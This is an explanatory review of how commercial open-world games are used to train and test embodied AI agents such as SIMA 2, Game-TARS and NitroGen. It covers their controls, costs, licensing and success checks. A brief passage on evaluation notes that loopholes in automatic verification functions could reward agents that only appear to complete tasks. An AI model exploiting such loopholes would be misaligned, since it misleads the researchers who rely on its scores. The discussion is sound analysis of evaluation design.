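# Commercial open-world video games as training environments for embodied AI agents: what their variety gives and what they leave out

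## What is an embodied agent, and how did research come to use commercial games?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a world from a position inside it and changes that world by acting through a real or simulated body. A household robot is an embodied agent, and so is a program that controls a character in a 3D video game, if it sees roughly what the character sees and has to walk to an object before touching it. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an embodied agent, because writing an answer doesn't give it a new view of its surroundings.

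Since about 2024, several laboratories have trained embodied agents on commercial open-world games. These are games made for sale in which the player moves freely through a large 3D world and chooses among many goals. The agents play much as people do, using the picture on the screen and a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a prominent example. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) defines embodiment as going beyond perception to take actions that change the environment, and learning from the results. Many agents learn this way only during training. Once researchers freeze the network, it still reacts to the results of its actions but learns nothing lasting from them.

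### The loop

In the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, a user asked SIMA 2 to look at some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. The agent confirmed the request, moved its character to one of the objects, read the on-screen text there, and replied that they appeared to be plants containing carbon. It had to act to get this information, and each action changed what it saw on the screen, which it used to choose the next action.

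The AI research group ByteDance Seed, in *Game-TARS* (2025), write this loop as a formula:

(rₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | oₜ, hₜ)

At step t the agent has an observation oₜ (the current frame) and a memory hₜ (a compressed summary of everything before it). From these, the trained network, called the policy π, produces some reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ. The sign ~ means the policy draws them from a probability distribution. The game then supplies the next frame and the cycle repeats.

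Most commercial games do not wait while the agent computes. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ZETA*, describe an agent for the crime game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) that takes in a frame every 200 milliseconds. The frame at time t determines the gamepad inputs for the window from 200 to 400 milliseconds later. In the meantime the previous command is still steering the car. (ZETA does pause the game when it needs a full review of its objective.)

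### How the agents learn, and what counts as a new game

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action that a human took in the same situation. Lu and colleagues recorded about 4,000 hours of people playing GTA V, with every gamepad input timestamped, and trained their model to reproduce the inputs from the on-screen images. This method doesn't require anyone to define success. But Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Player-1* that demonstrations cover only some of the situations an agent may get into. If the agent drives into a ditch that no human player drove into, it has no example to copy.

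Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent can surpass its human examples, but somebody has to specify the reward and the agent has to play a great deal. When rewards are rare, an agent exploring by itself may take a very long time to find any. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that recordings of human play can include purposeful behaviour that such an agent would be slow to discover. Several recent projects therefore start with behaviour cloning and then use reinforcement learning.

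They also usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning continues its training on narrower material. The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 by fine-tuning Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's Gemini models, on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary Gemini data. The result is a vision-language-action model, which is a pretrained model of images and text trained further to output actions. Robotics groups use the same kind of model.

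To find out whether an agent's learning carries over beyond the games it trained on, researchers keep a held-out environment, a game or world used only for testing. A zero-shot test uses a task or world on which the agent has had no training. These tests vary a lot in how new they are to the agent. Luo and colleagues distinguish between a new map, which usually changes the layout but not the controls or rules; a new mode, which can change the rewards or rules within the same title; and an entirely new game.

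Pretraining complicates this further. The SIMA Team kept Minecraft, the block-building game, out of SIMA 2's game training, but they expected Gemini to know what the game looks like and what its terms mean because the internet has so much Minecraft content. They present the Minecraft test partly as a measure of how much that knowledge helps. Their other main test game, the Viking survival game ASKA, only entered early access in June 2024, so Gemini had much less chance to learn about it beforehand.

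### What sets open-world games apart

In Go, both players see the whole board, and the rules determine who wins. Atari games keep a score. StarCraft II, a strategy game, runs in real time and hides part of the map, but the player sees the army from above and still wins or loses.

In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) describe SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2. They left out Atari and StarCraft II because they wanted games that most closely resemble physical embodiment, which for them meant a first-person camera or one just over the character's shoulder. They trained the agent to follow instructions in ordinary language rather than to maximize its win rate. They gave it no privileged information, meaning facts about the state of the game that a human player cannot see on the screen.

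An open-world game suits this because it has no single score to maximise. In Space Engineers, the player is an astronaut who can mine for resources, put up buildings, or build ships and rovers, and success depends on what the player was trying to do. The SIMA Team see a similarity to the physical world, which has no built-in rewards either. But without a score, researchers have to invent the goals themselves and find a way to check whether the agent reached them.

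The category of open-world games is not sharply defined. GTA V, for example, has both a city to roam and a scripted main story, and Lu and colleagues had ZETA play the story for 20 hours.

### From Atari to GTA

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), researchers trained a network on the raw pixels of Atari 2600 games. They got the best results to date on six of the seven games they tried, without adjusting the architecture for any of them. By 2015 the method, the Deep Q-Network, had been used to learn 49 games, as Moufarek and Bolton (2026) recount in *From Atari to EVE Online*. Each game had its own trained network, so Luo and colleagues class the method as per-game training. DeepMind's later systems AlphaGo (2016) and AlphaStar (2019) also specialized in one game each, Go and StarCraft II respectively.

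In December 2016, OpenAI tried something broader with *Universe* (2016), a software platform on which an agent looked at screen pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse across games, websites and other programs. SIMA used essentially the same interface more than seven years later. Kaufman (2016), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Virtual World, Google Opens DeepMind Lab*, put the initial catalogue at about 1,000 titles, and Dice Insights' *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016) named GTA V among them, although most of the games were 2D. OpenAI said it wanted a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, but Universe did not produce one. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, said of multi-game training in general that previous attempts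 had not succeeded.

Minecraft proved the more durable choice. Microsoft's Project Malmo had already turned it into a research platform by the time Universe appeared. Two 2022 projects then addressed the shortage of training material. Video PreTraining (VPT) used a modest set of Minecraft recordings with known key presses to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers from video the action a player took between frames. VPT then used that model to label the actions in a far larger stock of online video that had no record of them. MineDojo supplied configurable tasks and a large collection of Minecraft videos and text, and the SIMA Team later used 50 of its tasks in their held-out test.

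All of that work used a single game. Also in 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single set of weights for Atari, robot control and language. In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA 1 as a shift from individual games to a general agent that follows instructions. Its portfolio of more than ten 3D environments included both commercial games and research environments, which are simulated worlds that researchers build for experiments and can reset, modify and query.

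More work soon followed. In October 2025, ByteDance Seed published Game-TARS, which was trained on over 20,000 hours of recorded play. SIMA 2 followed in November, and then NitroGen, which learns from pictures and actions without language instructions. ZETA appeared in November 2026. Google DeepMind has meanwhile moved on to an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy, where Moufarek and Bolton hope to study memory and planning over weeks or months.

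Some AI systems that beat games fall outside this history. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents defeated the game's final dragon in a little over 27 hours. They did this by writing 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft character through code. The result is strong evidence about long-range planning and programming but hardly any about playing from the screen, since the library handled most of the seeing and moving.

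### The variety claim

In a figure caption in the SIMA 2 report, the SIMA Team argue that commercial games are an ideal setting for developing and testing embodied agents because they present "a near-limitless variety of 3D configurations, menus, and underlying environment dynamics". These three kinds of variety are quite different from one another.

3D configurations are the arrangements of terrain, buildings and objects, and the positions from which the agent sees them. Space Engineers has asteroids and planets, and a jetpack that lets the astronaut move and turn in any direction. Calling its configurations "near-limitless" is only a slight exaggeration, since the view changes every few steps and players keep building new things.

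Menus are the inventories, crafting screens and maps. Abi Raad and colleagues consider them an advantage of commercial games, because typical embodied research environments lack them, and compare them with the interfaces in tests of computer use. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that using menus is a software skill that hardly involves a body. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), a dataset of game clips for embodied agents, excludes menu navigation as passive content, along with cutscenes.

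Dynamics are the rules that determine what an action does. In GTA V, the same gamepad trigger fires a weapon when the character is on foot and accelerates when the character is in a car. Gravity in Space Engineers differs from place to place, and Goat Simulator 3 exaggerates its physics for comic effect. The agent has to work out which rules currently apply.

"Near-limitless" seems to overstate the variety of menus and dynamics. SIMA 2 trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. An agent can find new views within any of these, but each title has largely one set of menus and rules, with some extra variation like the GTA trigger. The SIMA Team acknowledge something similar about their tests in familiar games, where the agent starts from saved positions it never trained on but the menus, maps and items stay the same.

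### Three theses that often travel together

"Develop and test" contains two claims, and people who work on game agents commonly add a third, that such agents are on a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. ByteDance Seed makes all three in one passage, where it calls games an ideal platform for training and evaluating agents. OpenAI had presented Universe in much the same way. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others, so each needs its own name.

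The *testing thesis* is that games are a good measure of what an agent can do. *AI GameStore* (2026) presents a very strong version, in which the right way to measure general intelligence is to test machines and humans on a sample of all the games people have made or might make, giving both the same amount of play. A more modest version is only that games expose real gaps in agents' abilities, which is useful to know even if nobody ever trains an agent on a game. For *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) turned GTA V missions into 150 tasks, partly by rebuilding the scenes in their own software. The best AI system completed 70.9% of the tasks, while humans averaged 89.8%. The system's weak spots included flying and evading pursuers.

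According to the *training thesis*, practice in commercial games improves an agent more than the same effort would elsewhere. But Ouyang and colleagues found it hard to program rewards across many commercial games, so they built sixteen small environments and did their reinforcement learning there instead. Their agent then got much better at Minecraft, which was not among the sixteen. They had, however, first trained it on recordings of people playing 172 games. Games may well be more useful as a source of human examples than as a place for trial and error.

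The more ambitious *transfer thesis* is that training in games leads to general capability or to competence in the physical world. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), presents the agent as a significant step towards AGI and "a strong path toward application in robotics". The year before, Abi Raad and colleagues were more careful, writing that they hoped the lessons, and possibly the agents themselves, would apply to robots. Togelius is open-minded about that but observes that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." A good result in a held-out game is evidence for the training thesis, but testing the transfer thesis requires trying the agent, or a model that learned from the same data, on a robot or on work outside games.

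## What do commercial games offer that research environments do not, and at what cost?

The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games and three research environments. In Playhouse, a house laid out by an algorithm, an agent can cook or paint. In Construction Lab, it builds ramps, bridges and moving contraptions out of interlocking blocks. WorldLab has simpler tasks with doors, sensors and simulated physics. In their report on SIMA 1, Abi Raad and colleagues say they used both kinds of environment because commercial games have richer interactions and better graphics, while research environments let them teach a particular skill and quickly check whether the agent has learned it.

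Outside DeepMind, many research environments simulate homes because their builders want household robots. AI2-THOR and Habitat are long-standing examples, and ProcTHOR extends AI2-THOR with tens of thousands of generated houses. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates 1,000 everyday activities drawn from a survey that asked 1,461 people which ones they would like a robot to do for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a much larger collection of indoor scenes and objects for training and testing robots.

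| Property | Commercial open-world games | Research environments |
|---|---|---|
| Visual range | Whole planets in No Man's Sky, a Norse wilderness in Valheim, an alien landscape in Satisfactory | Mostly interiors; BEHAVIOR-1K adds gardens, shops, offices and restaurants |
| Objects and interactions | Hundreds of objects in a scene; flying, mining, trading, building, fighting | 169 object models in Habitat 2.0, over 9,000 in BEHAVIOR-1K, 130,000 in MolmoSpaces; mostly household tasks |
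| Menus | Inventories, crafting screens, maps | Rarely any |
| Rules of physics | Different in each title: changing gravity in Space Engineers, comic exaggeration in Goat Simulator 3 | Simplified everyday physics; liquids, cloth and heat in BEHAVIOR-1K |
| Speed | Real time, with a graphics processor for every running copy | From tens of frames a second to thousands of steps, depending on the detail |
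| Resetting | Load a saved game | Rebuild the scene from its settings |
| Access to state | The screen only, unless somebody has built an interface | Complete |
| Realism | Polished pictures of invented places | Often plainer pictures, sometimes more lifelike handling of objects |
| Licensing | The studio has to agree | Often open source; DeepMind built its own |

### What the games add

No Man's Sky has a galaxy of procedurally generated planets, which an algorithm builds instead of an artist. The player flies between them to gather resources and trade, so an agent has to find the same kinds of things in scenery it has never seen. Research environments seldom require this. Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForagerSim* that Habitat and ProcTHOR keep the agent inside a single building where little changes. Some research simulators are set outdoors, such as MetaUrban, which has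 city streets with pedestrians.

The newest research environments do offer a great many places and objects, though. Kim and colleagues' MolmoSpaces has more than 230,000 indoor scenes, including museums and cat cafés, and 130,000 object models. But its benchmark has only eight kinds of task, such as picking something up or opening a door. BEHAVIOR-1K, by contrast, has 1,000 activities in only 50 scenes.

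A commercial open-world game may have just one map, but it lets the player do many things that depend on each other. In Satisfactory, the player extracts raw materials, turns them into parts, and feeds the parts into longer and longer production chains to build a space elevator. A mistake in an early chain holds up everything after it. In Valheim, the player has to hunt, build shelter and sail while coping with hunger and cold. WorldLab's designers deliberately avoided this complexity and kept to a small set of intuitive mechanics so that they could test an agent on them cleanly.

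Benchmarks with many scenes and activities also often have crude physics, while those with good physics tend to have only a handful of tasks, according to Li and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they tested whether doors, drawers and other moving parts in their scenes moved as they should. In the hand-made rooms 99.1% passed, but only 65.2% did in the most varied collection, which they generated with the help of a language model. A commercial studio avoids some of this problem by spending years on one world, which researchers can then use for the price of a licence. This seems to be the strongest practical argument for commercial games.

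Commercial games also have the advantage of being made by different people. DeepMind's own research environments share an engine, the software that draws the world and runs its physics. Abi Raad and colleagues give the shared engine as one reason a version of SIMA 1 did well in WorldLab without training there. Valheim and Space Engineers share much less, so success in one after training on the other would be more impressive.

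It is less clear whether commercial games or research environments are more realistic. Musil and colleagues describe Habitat's interiors, some of which are scans of real houses, as photorealistic. But when Li and colleagues asked 60 people to score images for realism from 1 to 5, Habitat 2.0 averaged 1.74 and AI2-THOR 1.73, against 3.20 for BEHAVIOR-1K's own simulator. The scores varied a lot, and the survey did not include a commercial game.

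Abi Raad and colleagues acknowledge that several research environments have more realistic physical interactions than many of their games do. But according to Kim and colleagues, AI2-THOR and Habitat often rely on "magic grasps", which attach an object to the hand without simulating contact. Pressing a key to pick up a branch in Valheim is about as realistic. BEHAVIOR-1K does simulate liquids and cloth, but it uses a simple rule for heat, in which an object warms up when it is near a heat source that is switched on.

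A research environment can at least be compared with reality. Kim and colleagues modelled their own kitchen in detail, and across the robot control programs they tested, scores in simulation correlated at 0.96 with scores on equivalent real tasks. Valheim's world is fictional, so this comparison is impossible there.

Research environments can also make it easier to find out why an agent fails. In ForagerSim, a researcher can separately change what the agent senses, how large the world is, how mazelike it is, and whether there is smoke and loose rubble. Musil and colleagues reduced the senses to simple distance readings and found that agents trained by reinforcement learning searched open layouts surprisingly well but fell behind a human player in larger or more complicated ones. Conventional robot software that builds an explicit map did well there, so the trouble seems to lie in the agents'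 use of maps rather than in their vision. Such causes are harder to isolate with commercial games. If an agent does well in Satisfactory and badly in Valheim, it's very hard to tell why, because the art, controls, rules and goals have all changed at once.

Some of the games' advantages are also shrinking, because researchers have started to build with the games industry's tools. *SPEAR* (Roberts, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control programs made with Unreal Engine, a game engine that many commercial studios use. It has moved a person and a car through a detailed city, and it delivers 73 images a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. *SimWorld* (2025) uses the same engine and can generate an unlimited number of new environments. ForagerSim borrows Minecraft's method of creating the world only near the agent, which allows missions over tens of kilometres. So far these projects have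 copied the scenery and scale of games much more than their long chains of tasks.

### The costs of running a game made for players

Every running copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor (GPU). Abi Raad and colleagues say this is why they could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning projects often use. The games also run at the speed of human play.

Suppose an agent needs 100 million steps of practice. It could complete them in about nine hours in ForagerSim, whose simplest mode runs at more than 3,000 steps a second on a laptop without a GPU. In a real-time game, an agent that acts every 200 milliseconds, as ZETA does in GTA V, would need about 231 days. Running 1,000 copies of the game at once would reduce that to less than six hours but would require 1,000 GPUs.

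That comparison is too favorable to research environments, because ForagerSim's simplest mode gives the agent 19 distance readings (each with a label for the kind of object) and no picture. Musil and colleagues report that UnrealZoo, a research simulator with photorealistic worlds, runs at 83 frames a second on a powerful GPU. At one step per frame, the same number of steps would take two weeks. Much of the running time, then, comes from rendering pictures, and a research environment with good pictures needs that time too.

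This drawback mainly affects reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning trains on recordings of human play, so the game only has to run while people play it and when researchers test the agent. This helps explain why projects that use commercial games depend so heavily on human play.

Another problem is that the game keeps running while the agent computes. For SIMA 1, the delay included the time it took to send pictures and commands over a network. Abi Raad and colleagues paired each frame in the training data with the action the player took slightly later, so that the model learned to give commands that would still be right when they arrived. The human scores in *SIMA 2* also partly reflect the equipment, since the report lists delay among the reasons experienced players failed to finish tasks within the time limits, the shortest of which was three seconds.

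Commercial games are also harder to reset. In ForagerSim, three settings files define the world, the agents and the task, and the same random seed generates the same layout every time. The closest equivalent in a commercial game is a save file. Abi Raad and colleagues collected save files from expert play and wrote scripts that install the game, start it, get through the main menu and load the right file. They found that this took considerably more time and resources than loading a task in a research environment, and that it was hard to return the agent to exactly the same state. Save files also restrict them to situations that a player has reached. For example, they probably won't have files for two versions of a forest clearing that differ only in the position of one tree.

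Commercial games don't normally give researchers access to their internal state. Roberts and colleagues describe two ways researchers have turned such games into simulators. Either the game's developers write a special interface by hand, or researchers work from outside the game, capturing its graphics and sending it artificial key presses. The outside method gives researchers little opportunity to read or change the game's state.

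Commercial games can give researchers access to their true state, however. Researchers have built an interface for Minecraft, which is a commercial game, so the SIMA Team could use its true state to score their 50 tasks there. SPEAR can control any Unreal Engine program that includes its plug-ins, and adding them takes a single line in the project file. A willing studio could presumably open up an Unreal game with little work, but outsiders couldn't do the same because they don't have the project file.

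### How NitroGen stops the clock

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control time in a commercial game without its developer's help. A game normally uses the computer's clock to measure how much time has passed, and moves everything accordingly. The NitroGen software intercepts the clock and stops it while the model chooses an action, which pauses the game. The software then applies the action, lets the clock advance, collects the new picture and stops the clock again.

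Researchers can now use the game like a research environment, through the same standard programming interface, Gymnasium, in which a program sends an action and receives the next observation. The game's code is unchanged. The method works with any game that relies on the system clock for its physics, which Magne and colleagues say is common. It would presumably not pause an online game that keeps time on a remote server.

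Pausing the games so often might have disturbed the physics, so they tested it. They recorded people playing several games for five minutes each, in parts where nothing should happen at random. They then replayed the same inputs from the same starting point, once in real time and once with frequent pauses of random length. Both replays visibly drifted from the original, after about one minute in games with continuous controls such as joysticks and about three minutes in games with only buttons. Since pausing made no difference, they attribute the drift to small errors that build up over time.

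The test is fairly convincing for those games, at least for the first minute or so. It also shows how little control researchers have over a commercial game, since they could not reproduce the same five minutes of play even with the same start, the same inputs and no pausing.

The wrapper supports a suite of 30 tasks in ten games. Half the games are 2D, and only two are open-world. Eleven tasks involve combat, ten involve navigation, and nine depend on mechanics specific to one game. The model sees a single frame at a time and controls every game through the same virtual gamepad. An attempt usually lasts a few minutes, although a person might need hours of retries to succeed. The wrapper doesn't give access to the game's state, so people have to judge the results.

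In their main test, Magne and colleagues gave the model five attempts at each task, or 15 per game. With so few attempts, a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 25 percentage points above or below that in a single game by chance. Over all 150 attempts, the margin is about eight points, so the suite is better for comparing models overall than for identifying which games they are good at.

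NitroGen takes no instructions, so Magne and colleagues picked starting points where the image makes the task clear, such as fighting a boss. Their suite therefore measures whether an agent can do what a situation obviously calls for. SIMA's tests measure whether an agent can do what it was asked, so Abi Raad and colleagues try to avoid such scenes. They note that an agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may cut the carrot without having understood its instruction. They prefer scenes where several instructions would make sense, and ideally give different instructions from the same starting point.

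Stopping the clock also changes what the score means. A model that takes two seconds to decide to dodge does as well as one that takes a fiftieth of a second. Human players often lose a boss fight because they dodged too late, a problem the wrapped agent never has. Its success rate is therefore not directly comparable with theirs, and may be lower at normal speed. Magne and colleagues leave real-time play to future work.

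Pausing is still useful because it shows whether an agent chooses the right action even if the hardware is slow. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pauses its browser games for this reason. But if games are meant to prepare agents for a world that keeps moving, time pressure is one of the more useful things they provide, and SIMA's harder arrangement, which does not pause, looks better.

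### Permission, and the games DeepMind left out

DeepMind licensed its commercial games specifically for training and evaluating SIMA 2. The acknowledgements in *SIMA 2* thank ten companies. Three of the seven training games (Valheim, Satisfactory and Goat Simulator 3) came through one of them, Coffee Stain. ASKA and The Gunk, an adventure game that the team used for informal tests, came through Thunderful. The variety in an agent's training therefore depends partly on which companies agree to license their games. Another laboratory repeating the work would need its own agreements, whereas ForagerSim and MolmoSpaces are open to anyone.

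DeepMind also avoided a number of games that were scientifically interesting but violent, according to Abi Raad and colleagues. They worked with DeepMind's ethics and safety teams to draw up "red lines" for behaviour, and did not use games that crossed them. They worried that an agent might pick up violent or otherwise harmful behaviour, or stereotypes, from what it saw and did, which is a reasonable concern for an agent that learns by imitation.

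The rule excludes extreme violence but allows some fighting. In Valheim, players hunt deer and battle mythological monsters, and combat is one of the skills on which the SIMA Team report results. They don't name the games they rejected. GTA V would be an obvious candidate for rejection, yet its large modern city, full of traffic and pedestrians, is much closer to a real robot's surroundings than an alien planet is. DeepMind's portfolio includes some everyday settings. In Wobbly Life, for example, the player takes jobs around a town to save up for a house, but the character has floppy, rag-doll physics.

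The remaining games cover a fairly narrow range. In five of the seven training games (Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers and Valheim), the player mostly gathers resources and builds things. ASKA, one of the two main held-out games, has the same focus, and the SIMA Team acknowledge that it requires many of the same high-level skills. The work on SIMA 1 was also limited to single-player interactions, so the agent had no other people to cooperate or compete with.

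The team also wanted open-ended games and needed willing studios, so the ban on violence can't be the whole explanation. Without a list of the rejected games, we can't tell how much variety the ban itself removed. In NitroGen, by contrast, more than a third of the test tasks are combat, and the training videos are mostly of action games.

### Judging success when the game reveals nothing

In a research environment, a program can check whether the agent did what it was told. Li and colleagues write each goal as a logical statement about objects, for example that the food is cooked and is on top of a plate. Any arrangement that makes the statement true counts, so the agent can choose its own method. DeepMind's environments work in a similar way. Many of their tasks include distractor objects, and if the agent touches one, the attempt fails at once, even if the agent would have gone on to finish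 the task. In some tests, the researchers interrupt the agent with a new instruction to see whether it switches.

Commercial games do not indicate whether an agent has succeeded at arbitrary tasks like these. The simplest substitute is to compare the agent's predicted actions with what people did in recordings left out of its training, which doesn't require running the game. Abi Raad and colleagues found that this was a poor measure of actual performance beyond the most basic skills, so they had to let the agent play and then determine from the screen whether it had succeeded.

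A program can check whether an agent has completed a task by reading the text on the screen, because many games announce that the player has finished a quest, entered an area or picked something up. The SIMA Team also write checks based on pixel colours or the keys the agent pressed. Someone has to write each check by hand, but it can then run as often as necessary. People judge the remaining tasks by watching a video of the attempt. In *SIMA 2*, each video gets five independent ratings because raters do not always agree.

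Abi Raad and colleagues check some tasks by reading the screen, including "collect wood" in Valheim. An agent given this task might start in a clearing with trees, loose branches and stones.

If Valheim reported its state, a program could count the wood in the agent's inventory before and after. It would detect every success and correctly fail an agent that felled a tree but left the logs. But it would also pass an agent that ignored the instruction, wandered towards the stones and happened to pick up a branch on the way. The researchers could rule this out only by adding further conditions, as they do with distractor objects.

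The text reader looks for the message that the player has picked up wood. It is nearly as good as the inventory count, as long as the message appears and the software reads it correctly. Like the count, it passes an agent that picks up a branch by accident. But if it accepts the word "wood" anywhere on the screen, it might also pass an agent that opens a crafting menu listing wood as an ingredient, which the count would not do.

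Human raters can see how the agent got its wood. The judges for SIMA 1 had each played the game in question for at least 16 hours, and had instructions to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. They would probably fail the agent that picked up the branch by accident. But they cannot see the agent's intention, so two sensible judges could disagree about whether an agent that walks past the stones is looking for trees or is lost.

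Such strict judging lowers scores. Experienced human players passed only 60% of a set of No Man's Sky tasks when assessed by the same judges, who did not know they were watching people. Some players failed because they opened an unnecessary menu before doing what they were told. A score of 60% from these judges is therefore very different from 60% on a test where a competent person would score close to 100%.

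SIMA 2 also tightened the automatic checks by requiring, where it makes sense, that the text stay on the screen for several seconds. This works well for instructions such as "open the exosuit menu" in No Man's Sky. An agent that flicks through every menu will eventually open the right one, but only an agent that recognises it will stop there. The rule probably helps less with collecting wood, because a pickup message is likely to disappear after a fixed time whatever the agent does.

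Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after it succeeds. Applied to "collect wood", this limit would catch an agent that passes the older test every time by attacking every tree it sees, regardless of its instructions. But it also changes the task slightly, to "collect some wood and then stop". That suits a user who has another instruction waiting, though a person told to collect wood might sensibly go on to collect a whole stack, and would fail under this rule.

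The team also test chains of instructions, in which the agent gets each new instruction only after completing the last and must complete them all to succeed. Even an agent that completes each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a chain of three only about half the time.

As a result of the changes, SIMA 1 scores lower on the new tests than it did in its own report, so success rates from the two reports can't be compared directly. The checks matter for training too. During reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 earns rewards when a verification function decides that it has completed a task, and a loophole in such a function could teach the agent a bad habit. (When SIMA 2 practises on its own, a Gemini model scores the videos instead.)

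The evaluation methods also vary by game. The SIMA Team use both automatic checks and human raters in six of the seven commercial training games, but only automatic checks in Space Engineers and the held-out game ASKA. These checks cover only what a program can detect from the screen or the agent's key presses, so they miss much of what people do in a building game, such as designing a spaceship well.

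## How does one agent learn to play many games?

Valheim and Space Engineers have very different rules, but a person can play both with the same screen, keyboard and mouse. Recent game agents also take in the picture on the screen and output key presses and mouse movements, so researchers can train one network on recordings from both games. They no longer have to design inputs and outputs for each game, as they did for StarCraft II, where agents chose from commands specific to that game.

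A shared human interface also makes training data easier to get, because anyone who plays a game can supply examples of the key presses the agent has to produce. Abi Raad and colleagues give this and the ease of adding new games as reasons for using the keyboard and mouse in SIMA 1.

The drawback is that simple tasks take many actions. In Minecraft, collecting one log from a tree directly in front of the player takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. An agent that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. A "chop tree" command would avoid the problem, but someone would have to write such commands for every game. The difficulty of finding long action sequences by chance is a large part of why these agents start from human play instead of trial and error.

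### What the agents see and press

An action space is the set of actions an agent can choose from. The table compares the main agents with Pixels2Play, a smaller open model that Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*.

| Agent | Picture | Action space | Actions per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Video frames | Keyboard and mouse | 8 |
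| SIMA 2 | 720p frames | 96 keys, mouse clicks and relative mouse movements, all written as text | A chunk of several |
| Game-TARS | 640 × 360 pixels and up | Three primitives: move the mouse, click a mouse button, press keys | One for every 50 to 100 milliseconds of play |
| NitroGen | One frame of 256 × 256 pixels | Gamepad with 16 on/off buttons and 4 joystick values | 16 |
| Pixels2Play | 192 × 192 pixels | Up to 4 keys and 2 mouse buttons at once, plus mouse movement | One, 20 times a second |

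A 720p frame has 14 times as many pixels as NitroGen's input image and 25 times as many as Pixels2Play's. The extra detail probably matters most for reading menus and small text, since an agent can see an enemy raise a sword in a fairly coarse image. Yue and colleagues kept the visual input small so that their model could remember more past frames and still run at full speed on a home graphics card.

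These agents build each action out of parts, because a list of every possible action would be impractically long. With 96 keys and up to four pressed at once, there are about 3.5 million combinations before counting the mouse. SIMA 2 outputs a line of text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The same stream of text can also contain reasoning or a reply to the user. In Pixels2Play, the main network outputs a single compressed action, which a much smaller network expands into eight parts (four for keys, two for mouse buttons and two for movement). This runs about five times as fast as having the main network produce all eight.

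NitroGen uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into actions step by step. In training, Magne and colleagues take a real chunk of 16 actions, a, and some random noise, ε, and blend them:

aₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·a

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, ε, and at t = 1 it is the real chunk of actions, a. The network sees the blend and the current frame, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real actions. When it plays, it starts from fresh noise and moves a sixteenth of the way in the predicted direction, 16 times. This suits games because there is often more than one good move. If half the human players dodge left and half dodge right, a model that predicted the average would run straight into the attack.

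Planning 16 actions at a time gave smoother behaviour than planning one. Magne and colleagues also tried showing the model more than one past frame but found no benefit, probably because the right move in their action games is fairly obvious from a single frame. A single-frame design would work poorly for an agent that has to remember things it can no longer see, such as where it left its spaceship.

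### The same buttons with different meanings

The space bar may make a character jump in one game and do something else in the next. ByteDance Seed report in *Game-TARS* that, after its main training, their model tended to press the space bar to jump even when its instructions listed the up arrow as the jump key.

To train one model on many games, researchers changed the controls in the training data. They might replace every W in a recording with X, for example, and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". The model can then predict the right key only by reading the prompt. They also multiplied all the mouse movements in each training segment by a random factor, because how far a given mouse movement turns the camera depends on the game and the player's settings. The model has to work out the factor from how far the view turned after earlier mouse movements.

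NitroGen takes no prompt, so it can only infer what each button does from the picture. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that the players in their videos used different sensitivity settings and sometimes custom buttons, so the same input can have different effects.

Explaining each game's controls to the agent doesn't resolve conflicts between the games' rules. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, give the example of two small games in which the player steers left and right. The player has to steer towards platforms to land on them in NS-Shaft, but away from blocks in Cubefield. The two situations can look alike, so a model that learns from experts at both games gets contradictory corrections.

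Yi and colleagues' solution is to train a separate copy of the model, or expert, on each source game, test each expert on the other games, and give less weight to those that do badly. This requires no data from the new game the final model is meant to play. It works with a handful of browser games but would be harder to apply to SIMA 2's training games, since each contains many activities that could conflict. A large model with a clear instruction can presumably tell most of these activities apart, but the conflict is still a reason not to assume that adding another game always helps. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that using the same pretrained model in several settings does not by itself show that any skill has transferred between them.

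### SIMA 2's training, step by step

*SIMA 2* describes two main ways of recording human play. In the simpler one, a participant plays freely, usually from the start of the game, and afterwards adds descriptions of what they were doing at each point. This produces varied and natural play, but the descriptions are written in hindsight. Suppose a Valheim player wanders for half a minute, notices some raspberries and picks them, then labels the whole stretch "pick raspberries". A model trained on this might learn to wander for half a minute when given that instruction.

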